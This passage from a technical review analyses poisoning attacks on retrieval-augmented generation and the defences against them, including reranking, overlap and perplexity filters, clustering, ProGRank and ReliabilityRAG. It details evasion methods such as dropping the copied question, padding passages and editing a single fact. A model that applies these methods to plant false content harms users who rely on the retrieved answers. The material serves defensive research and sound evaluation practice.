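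The gradient-based attacks achieved only 1 to 2% even with retrieval fixed, so retrieval can't explain most of their failure, although Yin and colleagues say the attacks collapse before they reach the final model. The attacker's listings usually made the top ten but stayed low after reranking. The attacker had optimised the tokens for the recommendation step, and the same model responded differently when asked to rank the list.

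### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about reranking. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by about 70 points or more in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, while SilentRetrieval's fell by about 11 with MiniLM-L6. The choice of reranker probably doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used MonoT5 models, and Qian found that using one reduced exposure only modestly further. Chunking could account for much of the gap, since Qian's pipeline had no chunking stage. The passages also differ, because SilentRetrieval's keep much of a clean passage that already ranked first. PoisonedRAG's poor result is still surprising, because its passages state a direct answer straight after the question, and a reranker might be expected to score them highly. Running the same passages with chunking alone, reranking alone and both together would show which stage was responsible.

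Word overlap with the query can explain the hybrid results. Thornton's dense-only attack wasn't designed to match the query's words, and it disappeared from the results in a large store of relevant documents. Qian's attacker didn't optimise for BM25 either, but started with a clean passage likely to contain many of those words, and lost only 5.4 points of exposure in the top ten.

The attacker's objective matters more than access to gradients. Yin and colleagues' gradient-based attackers had full access to the model that ranked and recommended the products, but they optimised only for the recommendation and almost always failed. The adapted attacker in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* used substitute models to optimise for both retrieval and reranking, and remained almost as effective when the pipeline included both.

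## Defences and how well they have been tested

Each defence against poisoned passages targets one source of their advantage. Some reject text that copies the question. Others look for unusual vectors, fragile scores or near-identical passages, and a few accept some poison and try to outvote it. (Hybrid retrieval and reranking also work as defences.)

Many of these defences are filters, which can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of poisoned passages that a filter lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean passages that it rejects. False positives can also help the attacker. Suppose a filter rejects the clean passages at 0.69 and 0.66 in the running example before the retriever picks its top five. The cut-off then falls from 0.65 to 0.63, and a poisoned passage at 0.645, which used to rank sixth, enters the top five if the filter misses it.

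### Rejecting text that copies the question

The overlap filter that Sung and colleagues tested measures how much of the query a passage covers, giving rare words more weight:

C(q, d) = (total IDF of the query words found in d) / (total IDF of all the query words)

The filter checks a list of 50 candidates in order, rejecting every passage whose coverage reaches a threshold, until ten have passed. A passage that contains the whole question has a coverage of 1, so the filter rejects it at any threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the filter removed all such passages from the top ten in both collections. The table shows how much the filter harmed retrieval from a clean store, and how well it worked when each poisoned passage had only four of the query's words.

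| Collection | Threshold | Clean nDCG@10, no filter | Clean nDCG@10, with filter | Exposure, four query words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.95 | 0.465 | 0.440 | 78.0% |
| SciFact | 0.40 | 0.465 | 0.082 | 5.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.95 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 22.3% |
| NFCorpus | 0.40 | 0.267 | 0.065 | 0.3% |

On NFCorpus, even the mildest threshold halved the quality of clean retrieval. Its queries are often only two words long, so the filter can't distinguish a relevant passage that contains both words from a passage with the question copied into it. The filter reduced quality less on SciFact, where queries are longer and few clean passages contain nearly all of a query's words.

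The attacker can respond by leaving a query word out of the planted passage. In the earlier BM25 example with five equally rare query words, a short planted passage with four of them scored 5.61, and a clean passage with all five scored 5.00. The planted passage has a coverage of 0.8 and the clean one has a coverage of 1, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps the planted passage and rejects the clean one. Sung and colleagues describe this threshold as matched to the attack, and don't treat its success against full copies as evidence that it is a good general detector.

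### Looking for unusual text and vectors

Optimised token strings often read like gibberish, so they have high *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In the Natural Questions tests of *RAGPart & RAGMask*, unpoisoned documents had a perplexity of 143. Adding HotFlip-optimised tokens raised it to 989 for Contriever and 5,726 for ANCE, but adding a copy of the question lowered it to 119. A filter that rejects high-perplexity documents would therefore catch those with optimised tokens but miss those with the copied question.

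Xian and colleagues look for unusual vectors instead. Their detector uses a set of clean documents related to the queries the operator wants to protect. It measures how far a new document's vector x is from the average clean vector μ, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the clean vectors vary in each direction. If their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, moving one unit away from the average adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 4 in the second. Because poisoned passages are usually much closer to the query than clean ones, Xian and colleagues expect them to stand out in directions where clean text varies little.

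Estimating Σ takes many documents. With fewer documents than the vector has entries, the clean set has no variance at all in some directions, and the formula breaks down. The researchers therefore mix the measured variances with their average:

Σ = (1 − β) × S + β × (average variance) × I

where S is the measured covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a preprint from October 2026, gives an example of what can go wrong. An earlier draft fitted a related detector, DRS, on 199 documents with 384-entry vectors. It rejected 94.5% of clean medical passages, although the threshold was meant to reject 1%. With enough documents, the figure was 3.5%.

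Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection in almost all of their tests, and their method caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages. But they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean set's scores, so the method also rejects about 5% of that set. At that rate, it would reject about 134,000 passages from a clean store of 2.68 million. The rate could be higher for new clean documents, which may fit less well because they weren't used to determine Σ and the threshold.

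Xian and colleagues' main results don't include an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could start from a genuine passage and change one fact, roughly as SilentRetrieval does, which would probably keep the passage's vector closer to those of clean text. DRS, which also looks for shifts in directions where clean vectors vary little, missed 85% of PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. The two detectors use different formulas, so this result doesn't show that Xian and colleagues' detector would fail too, but it is a reason to test their detector independently.

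### Testing whether a high score is fragile

If a passage scores highly because of a short anchor, removing or diluting that anchor should lower the score sharply. RAGPart dilutes it by splitting each document into fragments, encoding them separately and averaging the vectors in groups. Five fragments make ten possible groups of three, so the retriever runs ten searches and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

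If two of the five fragments are poisoned, nine of the ten groups contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. *RAGPart & RAGMask* assumes in its robustness argument that a single poisoned fragment can't corrupt a group. Under that assumption, only those three groups are corrupted, and the other seven form a clean majority.

That assumption may not hold for a copied question. Suppose three fragments have vectors of length 1, one identical to the query's and the other two at right angles to it and to each other. Their average has a cosine of 0.58 with the query, an angle of about 55 degrees, which is closer than the 71 degrees typical of Contriever's clean passages. With the inner product, the average scores only 0.33, so dilution weakens the attack more.

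RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and, in each one, hides a segment of a few tokens at a time. It deletes any segment that lowers the similarity score by more than a set amount when hidden, then rescores the shortened documents and keeps the best. This can also damage clean passages, because the sentence that answers the question may be the one whose removal lowers the score most.

The tests covered four retrievers, and both defences reduced exposure for every kind of attack. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, while RAGMask harmed clean retrieval less. RAGMask runs the encoder many times for each query. RAGPart does most of its computation when building the index, but it has to search several vectors per document.

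The researchers also trained a language model to paraphrase false documents so that the retriever would return them, and penalised it for copying the question. This attack was harder to stop, though they consider the defences' performance acceptable. They didn't reward the model for getting passages past either defence, so this isn't a full test of the defences against an attacker who knows about them.

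A more basic limitation is that most of the poisoned documents in these tests were random documents with an anchor added. The paper acknowledges that its methods may fail if the false document is relevant on its own, such as a passage that places Mount Everest in Spain. PoisonedRAG's payloads are relevant on their own and, at least with Contriever, often reach the top five without an anchor. A defence that removes only the anchor's contribution would leave those passages in place.

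Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, test fragility in another way. They randomly drop some of the passage's tokens and some of the encoder's internal values, and repeat this 20 times. In each run r, they calculate a gradient gᵣ, which describes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the encoder's parameters. The consistency of these gradients is

Rep = ‖average of gᵣ‖ / √(average of ‖gᵣ‖²)

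It equals 1 if every run gives the same gradient and 0 if they cancel out. The penalty is −ln Rep, so two equally long gradients at right angles would give a consistency of 0.71 and a penalty of 0.35. A second penalty covers runs that are far from the average. The new score is

s′ = s − w × (sum of the penalties), with w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − m)))

where m is close to the top of the query's range of scores. The weight w is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring passages. But s is a cosine and the formula has no temperature, so a passage 0.3 above m gets a weight of 0.57 and one 0.3 below it gets 0.43. Every passage therefore loses roughly half of its penalty in score. Half of 0.35 is nearly three times the 0.06 between the first and fifth clean passages in the running example, so stability could easily count for more than relevance.

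ProGRank reduced the average success rate of three gradient-based attacks from 76–91% to zero on all three benchmarks, as judged by a language model. Yin and colleagues also designed attacks to evade ProGRank, and their average success rates stayed below 5%. When there was no attack, using ProGRank lowered word overlap with the correct answer (F1) from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, but raised the exact-match score from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions. The defence took 4.7 seconds per query.

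These results come from pools of only 50 clean passages per query and cover only the gradient-optimised form of PoisonedRAG. The black-box form uses an ordinary question as its anchor, and the similarity between a question and its copy may not be fragile in the way ProGRank relies on.

Developers could also train the retriever to reject poisoned passages by including attack text among the negative examples. *RAGPart & RAGMask* suggests adding more hard negatives to deal with false but relevant documents, but does not test this. Training on passages that copy the question might make anchors less useful. Training on false answers seems less promising, because a model that learns to rank one false claim about Everest lower has not learned which other claims are false.

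### Removing near-copies

An operator can also look for flooding by filtering out exact copies and passages with very similar vectors. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested such a filter on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions. The filter missed 67.8% of them when they began with the question and 98.9% when they didn't, because the shared question made some of the passages similar enough to catch.

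TrustRAG's first stage clusters the retrieved passages by their vectors, then removes groups whose members exceed fixed similarity thresholds. RAGDefender also clusters the passages, but it estimates how many are poisoned and removes that many of the most similar ones. The preprint reports a test of both defences' released code on PoisonedRAG's own text, with five planted passages per question and the top five results from Contriever.

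| Filter | Planted text | Poisoned passages retrieved per query | Share removed | Left per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Question and payload | 4.79 | 99.0% | 0.05 |
| TrustRAG | Payload only | 2.40 | 85.0% | 0.36 |
| RAGDefender | Question and payload | 4.79 | 71.4% | 1.37 |
| RAGDefender | Payload only | 2.40 | 59.6% | 0.97 |

TrustRAG did well by this count, but when the passages contained the question, it returned an empty list for 84 of the 100 queries. Poisoned passages had filled all five places for 86 of the queries, so removing them left nothing to answer from. A deployed system would need to fetch more candidates.

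Dropping the question made both filters less accurate but halved the number of poisoned passages reaching them. For RAGDefender, the reduction outweighed the loss of accuracy, so fewer poisoned passages got through overall, but more got through TrustRAG.

Attackers can also avoid these filters by planting a single passage, as in CorruptRAG, because there are then no near-copies to cluster. Clean passages can resemble each other too, particularly in specialised stores. In the preprint's re-implementation, TrustRAG rejected 66.5% of clean candidates from a financial store, 14.9% from Natural Questions and 1.4% from a medical store.

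### Why reranking for variety can leave exposure unchanged

*Maximal marginal relevance*, or MMR, reorders the candidates so that similar passages don't crowd the list. It picks passages one at a time, each time choosing the passage d with the highest value of

λ × Rel(q, d) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s)

where Rel is the passage's relevance to the query, and the maximum covers every passage s already chosen. The first choice has no penalty. Suppose k is 3, λ is 0.7, and the candidates are three poisoned variants and two clean passages. The variants have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to the clean passages, and the clean passages have a similarity of 0.6 to each other.

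| Passage | Relevance | Value for second place | Value for third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned 1 | 1.00 | Chosen first | – |
| Poisoned 2 | 0.98 | 0.401 | 0.401 (chosen) |
| Poisoned 3 | 0.96 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Clean 1 | 0.80 | 0.470 (chosen) | – |
| Clean 2 | 0.75 | 0.435 | 0.345 |

Sorting by relevance alone would fill the list with three poisoned passages. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) replaces one of them with a clean passage, but the query still counts as exposed because the first poisoned passage receives no similarity penalty. Exposure would fall only if MMR removed every poisoned passage, so the average number of poisoned passages per list is a fairer measure of MMR's effect.

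With λ at 0.7, Sung and colleagues found the same exposure with and without MMR, 100% on SciFact and 91.0% on NFCorpus. But nDCG@10 rose from 0.183 to 0.234 on SciFact, so MMR probably pushed some copies below relevant passages. On NFCorpus, it rose only from 0.160 to 0.164. Sung and colleagues don't report how many poisoned passages remained.

MMR could also do some harm by dropping correct passages along with poisoned ones. In the example, the second clean passage lost third place partly because it resembled the first. Extra correct documents made the attack less successful in Chen and colleagues' test, so dropping some of them might help the attacker.

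### Outvoting the poison

Some defences work without recognising poisoned text. *ReliabilityRAG* has the language model answer the question once for each retrieved passage. A second model compares the answers in pairs and marks the contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The language model then writes the final answer from that set.

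The method keeps exactly the clean passages if the comparisons are always right and fewer than half the passages are malicious. If the comparisons are sometimes wrong, then by a theorem in the paper, the chance of keeping any malicious passage becomes very small as the list grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and errors are rare enough.

The comparison model has to be more accurate for longer lists. With 10 passages, two of them malicious, it must keep its rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two clean answers below 6.3%. With 20 passages, four of them malicious, the limit is 3.1%. The model used in the paper scored about 91% on a standard test of whether statements contradict each other. That test has three possible labels, so its error rate isn't directly comparable with these limits, and the score doesn't establish that the model meets either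 one.

Flooding violates the requirement for a clean majority. In the earlier example with four poisoned passages and one clean one, the largest consistent set would be the four poisoned passages, so the system would discard the correct evidence. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* reports a similar failure with its own version of the defence. For each Natural Questions query, it mixed PoisonedRAG's five passages with five clean ones. The defence missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages and rejected 45.8% of the clean ones. Half of the candidates were poisoned, so this result doesn't test the theorem, but PoisonedRAG's usual setting gives the attacker an even larger share of the list.

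One poisoned passage might also be enough when few clean passages contain the answer. Suppose the poisoned passage ranks first, a correct one ranks second, and the other three don't answer the question. If those three contradict neither of the first two, either of the first two can form a consistent set of four with them. The tie-break then favours the poisoned passage because it ranks higher. This rule assumes that attackers struggle to reach the top of the results, which may be true of web search but often wasn't true of the plain retrievers described earlier.

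### Taking the question out of the poison

Many evaluations have used poison that is unusually easy to recognise. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used poisoned passages that contained the target question word for word. Another five used passages that omitted the question but had a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. Two used passages with neither the question nor another giveaway, and the published material on the other six was not detailed enough to tell.

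PoisonedRAG is one source of this confusion. Its released code puts the question in front of each passage, but its released text files contain only the payloads, so researchers who run the code are testing a different attack from those who download the text.

The preprint compared the two versions on Natural Questions, using the same payloads with and without the question. The store held 24,295 documents, and MiniLM retrieved ten candidates. Without the question, 93% of the poisoned passages were still among the candidates for their target query. The table gives each defence's miss rate, with its false-positive rate in brackets. The last two rows are the researchers' own defences: a filter trained on poison from other benchmarks, and a baseline that simply checks for the question's words.

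| Defence | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% (6.5%) | 76.3% (6.1%) |
| Perplexity threshold | 100% (0.5%) | 100% (0.5%) |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% (14.9%) | 7.0% (15.3%) |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% (2.5%) | 17.2% (11.7%) |
| Trained filter | 1.5% (1.0%) | 11.8% (1.4%) |
| Question check | 0% (2.5%) | 88.2% (2.3%) |

RAGuard (one of three projects with that name) flags passages with unusual changes in perplexity or unusual similarity to the query. It lost most of its value, while TrustRAG held up better because the five payloads for each question still resembled each other. The question check caught every poisoned passage in the original version with few false positives, so a good result on that version doesn't show that a filter can detect anything else.

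Removing the question makes a poisoned passage less likely to be retrieved. The 93% figure comes from a small store and a list of ten, and the preprint predicts a lower figure for a store of millions. In Zou and colleagues' test on the full Natural Questions store, leaving out the question halved the share of places that poisoned passages took. An evaluation should therefore count a passage as a successful evasion only if it both reaches the candidates and passes the filter. By that measure, about 71% of the planted passages evaded RAGuard when the question was left out.

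### How AUROC can hide the failure

Studies often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a deployed filter has to use a threshold. Suppose a filter rejects anything above 0.5 and all clean passages score about 0.1. The filter catches all the poisoned passages if they score 0.9 and none if a change in wording lowers their scores to 0.4, yet AUROC is 1 in both cases.

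RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 without the question, which at least gives some warning. The preprint's test on medical text is closer to the example. The poisoned passages there were much shorter than the clean ones, so the researchers padded them to a typical length with shuffled words from clean text. The table shows how the padding affected their trained filter.

| Measure | Original poison | Padded poison |
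|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Miss rate at the deployed threshold | 0% | 98.6% |
| Miss rate at a 5% false-positive rate | 0% | 32.1% |

One filter had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed nearly all poisoned passages that were padded with extra text. It had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so the padding made the poison look safe. Removing passage length from the filter's inputs reduced its miss rate on padded poison to 2.6%.

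Changing the threshold can fix only some of these failures. With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean passages, the trained filter would have caught about two-thirds of the padded poisoned passages. At the same false-positive rate, RAGuard would still have missed 79.6% of the poisoned passages that omitted the question, because its ranking had also become much worse.

A third edit was harder for the trained filter to detect. The researchers took real passages, changed only the target fact and matched the length to that of clean text. On Natural Questions, 86% of these passages were still retrieved, and the filter missed 95% of them. When the researchers instead removed both the question and the length difference from the medical poison, every retrieved passage got past the filter, but only 18% of the poisoned passages were retrieved.

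The preprint acknowledges substantial limits. Each test used 40 queries, one retriever, no reranker and a store of at most about 34,000 documents. The researchers re-implemented the published defences, although they also ran the released versions of TrustRAG and RAGDefender. They generated most of the poison from templates, and only the Natural Questions passages came from PoisonedRAG. Their two measures of the poison, question copying and length, were meant to predict which benchmarks would be too easy. For individual defences and attacks, the predicted direction was wrong in 40 of 90 cases.

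They also tuned an attack against only one defence, their own trained filter, and 97.7% of the attack's passages got through. They tested the other defences on the same passages without adapting the passages to each one, so an attacker who did might do better. The main comparison for RAGuard still holds, because the only change was the deleted question and the effect was large. However, these limits mean that the exact rates may not carry over to a large production system.

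### What a sound test reports

Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the survey did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used. The results in this section suggest reporting at least the following measures.

| Measure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Cut-off margin and lead margin, before and after the defence | Exposure alone can't separate a defence that barely keeps poison out from one with room to spare |
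| Exposure | It shows how often any poison reaches the language model |
| Poisoned passages per list | MMR can lower this number without changing exposure |
| Retrieval quality on a clean store | The overlap filter removed all full copies on NFCorpus but halved clean nDCG |
| False-positive rate at the deployed threshold | A filter can reach a low miss rate by rejecting most of the store |

Researchers should again put margins on a common scale, because a defence that rescores passages also changes the units. They should measure false positives on clean passages that were not used to fit the filter. They should also count empty lists, a check that would have revealed TrustRAG's problem immediately.

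Each measure needs to be reported for the same payloads with and without the query anchor. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* recommends a second control, for length, because on medical text its trained filter was barely affected by deleting the question but was defeated by padding. Defences should be compared at the same false-positive rate, since a stricter threshold can catch more poison even if the detector is no better.

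The attacker in the test should also know which defence is running. The attacker could then plant only some of the query's words if the defence is an overlap filter, or one passage instead of five if it is a clustering filter. Both changes are easy to test, and neither needs access to the retriever.
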